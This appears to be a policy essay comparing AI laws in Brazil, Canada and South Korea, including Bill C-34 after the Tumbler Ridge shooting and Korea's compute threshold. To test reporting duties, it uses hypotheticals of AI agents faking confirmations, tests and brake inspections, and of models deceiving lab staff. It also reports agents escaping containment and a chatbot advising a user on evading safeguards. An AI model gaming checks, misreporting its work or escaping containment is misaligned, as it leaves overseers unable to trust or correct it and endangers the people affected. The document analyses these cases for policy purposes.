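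Now suppose nobody dies. The system is supposed to have a nurse confirm every call it ranks as minor, but the city scores it on speed, and it starts marking calls as confirmed when no nurse has seen them. An auditor finds out two weeks later, though by luck every ranking was correct.

This would probably be reportable, because the definition of a serious incident covers a risk to life even if no one is hurt, although the authority's criteria could still exclude the case. A separate clause gives a firmer basis, since it covers near misses and does not depend on a deadline set later. It requires anyone in the supply chain who learns, after release, of an "unexpected and relevant risk" to people's rights to tell the sector authority immediately. But the clause is in the section on high-risk systems, so the maker of an ordinary chatbot might argue that it does not apply.

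Neither duty depends on whether the system deceived anyone. The ambulance case qualifies because a wrong ranking can kill someone. If a coding assistant tells a programmer that it has run tests when it hasn't, and the program works anyway, nobody's rights or safety are obviously at risk, and the developer could leave it unreported. The bill would also exempt research and testing before a system reaches the market or enters service, except for tests under real conditions. A laboratory that caught a new model deceiving its staff during an internal test would not have to report it.

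### Why the Chamber has not voted

A special committee of the Chamber held twelve public hearings on the bill between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). The speaker, Hugo Motta, and the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, then agreed that Ribeiro would deliver his opinion on 19 May 2026 and the full Chamber would vote on 27 May. They missed both dates. The law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) blames the delay on political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar.

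Copyright is one of those provisions. The bill would require developers to be more open about their training data and let rights holders authorise the use of their work and be paid for it. One senator had proposed removing the subject as too complex for a general AI law, but Gomes kept it in a revised form. CGI.br thinks an AI law must provide at least a basis for these rights. Including copyright won the bill support among artists, but it could also lead a deputy who favours incident reporting to oppose the bill over the cost of training a model on Brazilian songs.

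Industry objected from early on. Brasil de Fato reported resistance from the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta in December 2024. The Senate made concessions, including making the assessment optional and removing internet applications. But in July 2026 the risk categories, the treatment of generative models, the division of duties along the supply chain and the regulators' powers could all still change, according to Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026*.

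The government also had to propose part of the framework. Brazil's constitution generally reserves bills that create or reorganise executive bodies for the president, which is probably why the Senate only "authorised" the executive to set up a national system of AI regulators. Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance* dates the government's bill on that system to 8 December 2025, a year after the Senate vote. In March 2026 the Chamber attached this bill, which would formally make the ANPD the system's coordinator, to the main bill.

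On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reports three reasons: Ribeiro had not finished his text, other bills were blocking the agenda, and the Chamber needed to talk to the Senate, which has to consider any changes the Chamber makes. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still promoting the subject while campaigning in August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

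After the elections the Chamber turned to a different technology bill, on competition in digital markets, which would give the competition authority more power over large platforms. Vilanova (2026) reported on 17 November that the text was still under negotiation (*Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana*). By 3 December the Chamber had passed it, and Motta was celebrating the result (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*). The AI bill seems to have had neither an opinion from Ribeiro nor a vote by then.

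Politicians gave many reasons for the delay, but they did not cite a lack of evidence that AI is dangerous. A weakness of writing the law first is that regulators could use the ten criteria to account for new evidence quickly, but only once Congress passes the bill. None of the bill's duties depends on how much evidence has accumulated in the meantime.

### What regulators did without the law

The ANPD already enforces Brazil's data protection law, which gives it some influence over AI systems that use personal data. It also set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which selected companies test their products. The first cycle began on 18 March 2026 with three companies working on the security of AI agents, real-time railway management and a medical assistant. The ANPD published its first report on 2 July and planned to run the sandbox until December.

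The sandbox produces evidence about how to govern AI. According to Chambers, the first report found room for improvement in security, transparency, anonymisation and how companies document their evidence. The participants are volunteers, as in Singapore's case studies, so the ANPD will learn little from them about how often AI systems fail.

Other public bodies wrote binding rules for their own fields:

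- The telecoms regulator, Anatel, adopted eight mandatory principles for AI in April 2025, including reliability and transparency.
- The National Justice Council set rules for AI in the courts in 2025, and judges remain responsible for their decisions.
- The Federal Council of Medicine adopted rules in February 2026, in force from 26 August, that forbid AI systems to give patients a diagnosis directly.
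- The Superior Electoral Court restricted certain new AI-generated content from 72 hours before voting until 24 hours after it.

The medical rules would give the invented city some protection, because doctors keep the final say over treatment. But as TozziniFreire and Chambers describe them, none of these measures creates a general duty to report AI incidents. If a failure crossed several fields, several authorities could still each learn of only part of it, or none could learn of it at all.

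### The video and the children's law

Congress moved much faster on children's safety online. On 6 August 2025 the YouTuber Felipe Bressanim Pereira, known as Felca, published a video about people who sexualise children for online audiences and about the recommendation algorithms that spread the material. The video drew tens of millions of views within days, and Motta cited it when he promised to bring bills on the subject to a vote. The Chamber passed one on 20 August, the Senate approved the revised text a week later, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed it on 17 September.

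The result, Law 15,211/2025, came into force on 17 March 2026. It applies to online services aimed at children and to others that children are likely to use, including many chatbots, games and social networks. Chambers explains that providers must consider children's safety and privacy from the design stage. The law covers profiling, targeted advertising, parental supervision and design that encourages compulsive use by children. The ANPD oversees the law and has started by monitoring app stores and operating systems.

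The evidence that the video triggered this law is unusually good. The speaker cited the video, the vote followed within two weeks, and the law covers the same subject. But the bill predates the video. A senator introduced it in 2022, and the Senate approved it in late 2024, shortly before passing the AI bill. The two bills therefore reached the Chamber at about the same time, and this one became law in under a year.

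Congress does not seem to respond only to outrage, since the Chamber passed the digital markets bill without a comparable scandal. The children's bill was also narrower than the AI bill and raised no dispute over paying musicians for training data. The video made further delay embarrassing when a nearly finished text was available, though it probably changed few deputies' views of child exploitation.

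Deception by an AI system would be harder to use in this way. The ambulance auditor would have a log file showing confirmations that no nurse gave, but could not point to a victim. A patient's death might create enough pressure to revive the AI bill, but deputies could also choose a narrower one. Two more AI bills arrived in February 2026, according to the law firm Demarest's *Artificial intelligence reignites debates in the Brazilian House of Representatives* (2026). In June a Chamber committee approved another, on consumers' rights, that includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Any of these would be easier to pass in three weeks than a general law, but might omit the reporting duty that would have covered the faked confirmations.

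## Canada: from a general AI bill to laws on particular harms

Unlike India, which began with guidance and moved towards a general AI law, Canada introduced a general AI bill in 2022 and decided not to replace it after it lapsed in 2025. By early December 2026 the government had two narrower bills before Parliament, one on online safety and one on privacy, but neither had become law. The online safety bill covers chatbots, probably in part because of a mass shooting in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police.

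### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government tabled the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. According to the law firm WeirFoulds, AIDA's provisions for "high-impact" AI systems would have included risk assessments, measures against bias, public reporting, ministerial orders and new offences.

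Under the bill, whoever was responsible for a high-impact AI system had to notify the minister as soon as feasible if its use caused material harm or was likely to. The government would set the criteria for "high-impact" later by regulation. The minister could demand records, order an audit and, where there was a serious risk of imminent harm, order the company to stop using the system.

For example, if software that reads hospital scans began to miss tumours, the company running it would have had to notify the minister even if no patient had yet been harmed, because likely harm was enough. But this duty would have applied only if the regulations classed such software as high-impact, and nobody had written those regulations. The bill defined harm as physical or psychological injury to a person, damage to a person's property or economic loss, but it did not say how serious harm had to be to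 count as "material". AIDA therefore had a signal, people to judge it and consequences, but it left the threshold for "high-impact" blank and the threshold for "material" harm vague.

Civil liberties groups and businesses both objected that the bill did not define which systems it covered. Civil liberties groups feared that ministers would leave out dangerous systems. Businesses worried about having their own systems included, and complained that they could not plan without knowing whether the law applied to them. Civil liberties groups also disliked having the minister of industry enforce the law, since the same minister was responsible for promoting the AI business. The bill also exempted federal institutions, including the national police.

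In late 2023 the government proposed naming seven classes of high-impact use in the bill, such as hiring, health care and policing, and adding duties for general-purpose systems. That answered part of the complaint, but some companies then found the classes too broad. A parliamentary committee was still working through Bill C-27 in January 2025, when Trudeau had Parliament suspended. The bill lapsed, along with its privacy reforms, which had wider support.

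### The case against a general law

Evan Solomon became Canada's first minister for AI in 2025, under Prime Minister Mark Carney. Solomon began by saying that the previous government had "over-indexed" on regulation, according to *AI for All, Details to Follow*, a commentary by Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa.

On 5 February 2026 the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics had an hour to question Solomon. The transcript, *Evidence* (2026), records promises of legislation on privacy and data, but no condition under which he would support a general AI law. Solomon was reluctant to set a threshold even in a simple case. Michael Barrett, a Conservative, said that the tax agency's chatbot had cost $18 million and gave wrong information 66 per cent of the time, and asked whether that was acceptable. Solomon replied that the goal was the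 highest accuracy.

Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois asked what the government would do about superintelligence. Solomon, the minister, said that leading Canadian researchers disagreed about the danger, and that the government's job was "not to be cheerleaders or doomsayers". He then pointed to the country's AI safety institute and the coming legislation on privacy and data, though a privacy law would do little about a system its makers could not control. When Thériault raised a recent cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human help, Solomon pointed to a cyber security bill already before Parliament.

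Mark Schaan, a senior official who had developed Canada's first regulatory approach to AI, called the need for general AI legislation "an open debate" and said that existing laws left a lot of room to deal with harm. For instance, medical device examiners could learn to judge devices that use AI, and privacy law could require companies to explain automated decisions. This reasoning is close to the gap test, but Schaan did not say how the government would find out whether existing laws had failed.

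Four months later, on 4 June, Carney launched a national AI strategy called "AI for All". The Prime Minister's Office (2026) promised that the strategy would bring new legislation over five years. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), that legislation consists of laws on privacy and online safety. The government also promised work on marking AI-generated content, a voluntary certificate for trustworthy products, and $50 million for the safety institute. The strategy says that "monitoring and reporting on AI incidents" helps people make informed choices, but the actions listed under that statement do not include a reporting system.

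Neither the strategy's chapter on protecting Canadians nor its conclusion sets a condition for a general AI law. The government promises only to "review and update" the strategy, because AI is moving faster than any strategy can anticipate. It justifies having rules by arguing that people won't use technology they distrust. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI in a survey the strategy cites, and half of Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity. The government wants 60 per cent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 per cent. If distrust slowed adoption, ministers would presumably have a reason to regulate more. But public trust is a poor signal of alignment failures, because the public can't react to a failure that a company doesn't disclose.

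Geist thinks Canada was justified in dropping the idea of an Act like the EU's, given the EU's trouble implementing its own law. He is more critical of the lack of transparency rules, because he considers such rules the most practical and widely supported place to start. He also doubts that more money for the safety institute can deal with problems such as automated hiring or police use of AI.

### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

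On 10 February 2026, five days after Solomon's appearance, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The victims were the attacker's mother and 11-year-old brother, killed at home, and five students and an educator, killed at the local secondary school. The attacker then died by suicide. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

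OpenAI had detected the attacker's account, which described gun violence, in June 2025 through its scans for misuse, including signs that a user may be furthering violence. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. Some safety staff wanted to tell the police, but OpenAI banned the account without contacting the police.

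OpenAI's threshold for referring a user to the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it said it had found no credible or imminent planning, according to AM 920 The Answer's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. A private company therefore held all four parts of a trigger. The signal was the flagged account, OpenAI had set the threshold, its staff decided that the case fell short, and the consequence was a ban instead of a call to the police. No public reporting rule required the company to share any of this with the Canadian government.

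After the attack, OpenAI employees contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The public learned of the earlier ban from the press about ten days after the shooting. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter. The premier of British Columbia, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

After the ban, the attacker used ChatGPT through a second account. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the magazine Mother Jones published the first public description of that account's contents in September. The magazine's reporter, Mark Follman, had seen large parts of the chat history. He found long violent fantasies and discussions of weapons, and wrote that the chatbot sometimes refused to engage but had also advised the attacker on getting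 round its safeguards. OpenAI declined to answer his questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account.

This was mainly misuse, because a person sought help with violence and sometimes got it. The reported advice on safeguards is harder to classify. OpenAI did not intend its model to help a banned user avoid detection, but the model may have just been answering a question, with no aim of its own. OpenAI controls most of the evidence that could settle this.

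### What the government asked for and what it got

The government first put pressure on OpenAI. Federal officials met the company and ministers indicated that they might act, according to arcanistzed's blog post *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*. OpenAI then told the government it was strengthening its criteria for referring users to the police. It has since said that under the new protocol it would refer the first banned account to the police if it discovered that account today.

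The same case would therefore have a different outcome because OpenAI had rewritten an internal rule. The change may well be an improvement, but OpenAI could rewrite the rule again, and its promise does not bind other chatbot companies.

There are good reasons not to make companies report every alarming conversation. If ten million Canadians used a chatbot and its filters flagged one in ten thousand of them each year for violent talk, the police would receive a thousand names a year, and perhaps one person would be planning an attack. The rest might be novelists, angry teenagers or people in despair who would stop confiding in anyone if the police visited them. Geist warned in June that compulsory reporting could turn AI companies into "surveillance arms of the state". He preferred transparency, consistent standards and liability for companies that break their own policies.

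But some of these objections are weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case, where employees had already reviewed the account and some wanted to call the police. A duty to report only accounts that a company has banned for violence after human review would produce far fewer names. The government could also require companies to report statistics without identifying anyone. If a regulator had known how many accounts OpenAI banned for violence in 2025 and how few it referred to police, the regulator could have questioned the threshold before the shooting.

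AIDA would probably not have changed the outcome. OpenAI would have had to notify the government only if ChatGPT counted as high-impact or fell under the proposed rules for general-purpose systems, and if the company concluded that ChatGPT's use was likely to cause material harm. OpenAI saw no credible planning, so it probably would not have concluded that. Even if it had, it would have notified the minister of industry, who had no obvious reason to pass a name to the police in British Columbia.

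### Bill C-34 and chatbots

Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It is the first Canadian bill to regulate AI chatbots directly, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-34*. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* lists three duties for companies that run them:

- reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content;
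- take emergency measures in crisis situations;
- reduce the risk that the chatbot engages in harmful behaviour.

The bill would also ban chatbots from posing as humans, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). Companies would have to publish digital safety plans that explain how they meet their duties, and a new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the law. Penalties could reach the greater of $10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, and could be higher for offences.

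According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the safety plans would have to describe any protocol the company has for alerting the police and how often the company uses it. This requirement comes closest to addressing what went wrong in Tumbler Ridge. It would expose a company's threshold for alerting the police to criticism, but would not require the company to call them. The duty to take emergency measures might go further, depending on how regulations define a crisis. A user who says "I want to die tonight" is clearly in one, but a user who discusses shootings for weeks without naming a date may not be.

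The bill would not generally require companies to search for harmful content, according to *Bill C-34 at a glance*, by the law firm Osler. OpenAI found the attacker's account only because it was already scanning for misuse. If the law required companies to disclose what they find but not to look for it, a company could avoid some embarrassment by scanning less. The chatbot duties may counteract that incentive, since it is hard to reduce a risk without monitoring it.

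The duty on harmful behaviour could cover some alignment failures. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a model update that had unintentionally made the model too eager to flatter users. arcanistzed suggests this was another reason why the bill covers chatbots. If such a model encouraged a user's delusions, the duty would require the company to deal with the problem, whatever the cause. But the bill applies to chatbots that the public can use, so it would not cover the same behaviour in a model used only inside a company.

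### Did the shooting produce the bill?

Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026), the press release for the bill, cited accumulated harm, saying that "online harms are intensifying" and mentioning sexual exploitation, cyberbullying, self-harm and mental health problems among children. Most of these harms are older than ChatGPT, and the government had already tried to address them with an Online Harms Act, which lapsed in January 2025 along with AIDA.

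The shooting probably had more influence on the rules for chatbots. The Online Harms Act had no separate regime for them, as arcanistzed notes. Solomon mentioned only harms from social media when he described Miller's work to the committee on 5 February. Four months later, the bill also covered chatbots. This timing is fairly good evidence of the shooting's influence, although governments elsewhere were also becoming concerned about chatbots and children, and the two ministers might have added chatbots to the bill anyway.

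The rest of the bill has less to do with Tumbler Ridge. Its best-known measure is a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, and the attacker was 18. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that Miller cited the shooting before the heritage committee on 1 December, but as an example of the consequences of online hate rather than of a company keeping a warning to itself. As in Brazil, where a video about the sexualisation of children helped to pass a law on children's safety online, a shocking case gave new force to a proposal that lawmakers already had.

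The House of Commons debated the bill in October and sent it to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. As of 5 December, one day of public testimony remained, and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form.

The scope of Bill C-34 is still unclear. The cabinet would decide which categories of service the law covers, and in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) counts dozens of important issues that the bill leaves to later regulations. One member argued that settling them all would take a bill of 1,500 pages, which Geist found implausible. AIDA's critics had made much the same complaint about high-impact systems, but unlike with AIDA, Parliament can at least see which harms Bill C-34 is meant to prevent.

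### Bill C-36 and automated decisions

Bill C-36, which Solomon tabled on 15 June, would replace the law that has governed how businesses handle personal information since 2001. It revives the privacy half of Bill C-27 without AIDA. According to the law firm Hicks Morley (2026), businesses would have to be open about their use of automated systems for significant decisions about people and give an explanation to those affected. Fines could reach $25 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue for some offences, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

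The government justified the bill by saying that existing rules, more than 25 years old, did not reflect AI, automated decisions, deepfakes or the mass collection of children's data, according to Digital Watch's *Canada seeks stronger privacy rights through new digital governance law*. As with India's Information Technology Act, the law's age does not explain the bill's timing, because Canada's government had wanted to replace the law well before ChatGPT existed.

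The right to an explanation could occasionally reveal an alignment failure. A landlord might score its screening software on low repair bills, and the software might learn to reject applicants who had reported broken heating in previous homes. A rejected applicant who asked why could then learn of this unintended rule. But this works only if someone asks and the landlord understands the software well enough to answer. The explanation also goes to the applicant, so a regulator would hear about the problem only if she complained.

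Parliament has been slower with Bill C-36. The bill had no recorded second-reading debate by late July (Parliament of Canada, *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session*), and on 19 September it was still waiting for the autumn session (Rijo, 2026, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*). If it passes, the new rules may not take effect until about 2030 (Parliament Audit, 2026, *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History*).

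### A failure outside both bills

Separate bills have an advantage over AIDA because a dispute over high-impact systems can no longer block privacy reform. But they miss AI systems that neither talk to the public nor make decisions about individuals. For example, a mining company might use an AI agent to schedule truck repairs. If managers score the agent on how many trucks are running, it might start marking brake inspections as complete when no mechanic has done them. Bill C-34 would not apply because the agent is not a public chatbot, and the agent has made no decision about a person that Bill C-36 would require the company to explain.

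AIDA might have required the company to notify the minister, because bad brakes are likely to injure someone, but only if the regulations had classed the agent as high-impact. Without AIDA, the case falls under workplace safety rules, the kind of law Schaan prefers. Those rules already require working brakes. An inspector who tested a truck could find the fault, but one who checked only the maintenance records would see a full set of completed inspections.

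## South Korea: a computing threshold written into law

South Korea's government has put a numerical threshold into law, whereas Canada's lapsed AI bill left its main threshold for ministers to set later. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and imposes safety duties on the companies behind the largest AI systems. The implementing presidential decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of training. Korea is the only one of the eight countries with such a threshold in force. On 4 December Anthropic said that most of the models it released in 2026 took less training than that.

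The Ministry of Science and ICT chose the threshold after looking at foreign rules, including an American standard of 10²⁶, and advances in the technology. Neither shows the size at which models become dangerous.

### Three conditions at once

Article 32 of the Act requires companies to find, assess and reduce risks while they develop and run a covered system. They must also set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the science minister. 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, a report for the technology site ZDNet Korea, lists the decree's three conditions for a covered system:

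- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations in total;
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

A system must meet all three conditions, so the second and third can only exempt systems that already meet the computing threshold. A harmless model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would be exempt from the duties, but the ministry could not impose them on a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10²⁵. The EU's rule is more flexible. It presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

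The law firm Baker Botts describes a draft notice that sets deadlines for the Korean duties. A company would have to submit its results within three months of confirmation that its system is covered, then every year. It would have one month to report a material change or a new risk, and seven days to report a serious incident. If a covered model began to hide its actions from its supervisors, the developer would probably have to report the new risk within a month, even if nobody had been hurt. Few of the duties in the other seven countries would give a government such early notice.

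Which incidents Korea's seven-day duty covers depends on how the ministry defines "serious". *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in its own law. Korea's duty could miss a similar case if the ministry defines seriousness by the damage done.

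### High-impact uses

The Act also regulates some systems, which it calls "high-impact", based on what people use them for, whatever their size. The list of uses in CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, includes assessing school pupils and decisions by public bodies that affect the public. The government can add areas by decree.

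According to the law firm Cooley (2026), a company that runs a high-impact system must:

- give a meaningful explanation of its results, the main criteria behind them and its training data;
- adopt a plan to protect users;
- let people supervise the system and intervene;
- document what it has done to make the system safe and trustworthy.

It must also try to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it builds the AI into a product. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that this category is separate from the one based on compute and that a system can belong to both. A very large model that screens loan applications might be subject to two sets of duties.

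In January the government said that no domestic service was yet high-impact, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The government was thinking of fully automated systems in critical sectors, such as fully self-driving cars. Many real cases are less clear. In November Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, told a seminar in Seoul that if a bank employee consults an AI system's score before deciding on a loan, somebody has to work out how much the score influenced the decision (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

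Kang also saw a possible loophole for AI that a company builds for its own use. The Act applies to businesses that "provide" AI, and a bank could argue that it provides loans and merely uses AI to assess them. Business groups seem to think the Act covers such AI. According to 박 (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*, the Federation of Korean Industries has complained that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as services for customers. If the bank's reading is right, a frontier developer might make a similar argument about a model it uses only in its own laboratory, where some of the earliest signs of an alignment failure would appear.

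### How to count the operations

A common approximation for training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Predicting the next token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter for each token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only those count towards the total.

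The models in this table are invented.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | EU presumption (10²⁵) | Korean line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| 300 billion | 40 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |

The middle model's training compute is more than seven times the EU's threshold but 28 per cent below Korea's. It would reach Korea's threshold if its developer trained it on about 56 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion.

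The formula works best for pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. The model generates many attempts at each task, so the developer's records are a better guide to the compute used than the formula. The Korean rule refers to cumulative compute, which suggests that this later training counts too.

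The Korean threshold is a total number of operations, so a slow group of chips that runs for a year can reach it just as a fast one can in a month. The Stimson Center and the law firm ZwillGen both describe it as operations per second, which would measure how fast a computer is.

### Anthropic's models and the Korean line

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. These models therefore don't meet South Korea's first condition, so Article 32 doesn't apply to them, however capable they are.

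The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov observed in a reply to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, having used more. Nesov guessed that several versions of Opus, a less powerful Claude model, were below the threshold. If that is right, Korea's threshold could still cover the best models but would miss capable ones just behind them. Companies also use those models as agents, and they too could delete a customer's records.

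Kaplan also said that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Nesov, for example, had estimated that the initial training of one generation of Opus took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and lowered that estimate after the announcement. A Korean official who relied on such estimates might have sent a demand to a company that had no obligation to the ministry. The developer knows the real figure but may have little reason to disclose it.

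Kaplan's data also show how much a model can improve after pretraining. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capabilities index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than its o3 model at predicting text, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A count of all training operations would include the reinforcement learning that probably explains much of the difference, but it would not measure how much ability each operation added.

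### Why a fixed number misses more over time

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, for example through better data or a more efficient design. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year, and after about fifteen months it would fall below the EU's figure as well. If the cut were only threefold a year, it would take about two years to fall below the EU's figure.

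The decree's computing threshold stays the same in the meantime, so developers can build increasingly capable models without reaching it. Leading companies will probably do so first, and they at least have safety teams and a reputation to protect. Smaller companies, which a regulator may not have heard of, will follow once the methods spread.

Developers have also been spending more on compute, which pushes more models over any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. These forecasts depend partly on public estimates of training compute, so they may be too high if Kaplan is right about those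 estimates.

The two trends would require opposite changes to the compute threshold. If the ministry raised it to keep its list short, it would miss more of the efficient models, but lowering it to catch them would also bring in dozens of weaker models whose developers had used a lot of compute.

### The case for a compute threshold

Compute still has advantages over other signals. A developer knows the rough figure before training begins and has little room to dispute the final one, which comes from records of chips and hours. A phrase such as "broad and serious effect" is much easier to dispute. A compute threshold also excludes almost everyone else, since a firm that makes software for dentists will never come near 10²⁶ operations.

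*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute thresholds only as a first filter. It recommends using them to find models that deserve a closer look through notification, evaluations and risk assessments, whose results can then help decide what safeguards a model needs. It also advises regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. Kaplan's figures barely weaken this argument, because a first filter may miss some models if a regulator has another way to find them. The Korean rule, however, has no other way to bring a model under Article 32.

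ITIF, an American think tank, is more critical in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). It calls compute thresholds a blunt obligation and would prefer oversight based on how systems perform. Such oversight would require reliable capability evaluations.

The simplest fix is to update the threshold regularly. The Korean government can do this without a new act because the threshold is set by decree. But if efficiency improves sixfold in a year, an annual review would always be well behind.

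A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would rise as runs grow. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of that run, and forecast that it would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year. But the regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies don't always publish. The rule would also miss a small model that is unusually good for its size.

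Regulators could also consider the developer. Some American states take its size into account, which would help with a company that trains many efficient models just below the threshold. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company's total supply of it may be a better warning sign than the amount it uses for one model.

Kaplan's own proposal relies less on compute. It would combine tests of the finished model's abilities with measures of how well the model can escape monitoring and how much of the work of developing new systems is done by AI. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. Kaplan designed the proposal to help companies decide when to slow down. A government would need legal access to the same information before it could base a law on the idea. Anthropic is also an interested party, because any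 such law would apply to it.

The most relevant amendment to Korea's law is already before the National Assembly. On 3 August, opposition member Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues proposed letting the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). The bill would let the government manage a dangerous model trained with 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, provided that officials knew enough about the model to designate it.

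### The first year of enforcement

When the Act took effect, Korean officials believed that no existing model met the criteria for the safety duties, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. By early December 2026 the government had apparently still not named a model that did. Mythos and Fable could qualify if Nesov's guess about their training is right and the ministry finds that they meet the other two conditions.

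The penalties are small for companies of this size. The Act as passed sets a maximum administrative fine of 30 million won, about US$20,000. If a developer neglects its duties under Article 32, the minister must first order it to stop or correct the breach, and can fine it only if it disobeys. A company can be fined without such an order for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, or for failing to appoint a representative in Korea. International Trade Administration's *Market Intelligence*, an American government guide for exporters, explains that foreign AI companies without a Korean office may need such a representative. A frontier developer would probably care more about the embarrassment of a public order than about the fine.

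Even these fines are on hold until January 2027, under a grace period that began with the Act. On 8 December the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend it, arguing that the detailed criteria were still not final. Small firms and start-ups also said they were not ready (김, 2026, *경총 "AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야"…중소·스타트업도 "준비 안 됐다*). The complaint about the criteria has some merit, given the confusion over high-impact systems. It is a weaker reason to delay fines for developers of the largest models, who can at least check the first condition against their own records.

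The law's first year has therefore produced more questions than cases. By late September the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about the transparency duties (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Officials can learn from these queries which rules companies find confusing, but very little about how AI systems behave.

The government is already revising the Act. A working group began drafting amendments in September and is also considering AI agents and robots (이, 2026, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*). One of nine amendment bills that legislators introduced between 22 June and 3 August would require companies to set the limits of an agent's authority in advance. Such a rule could apply to an agent built on a model trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

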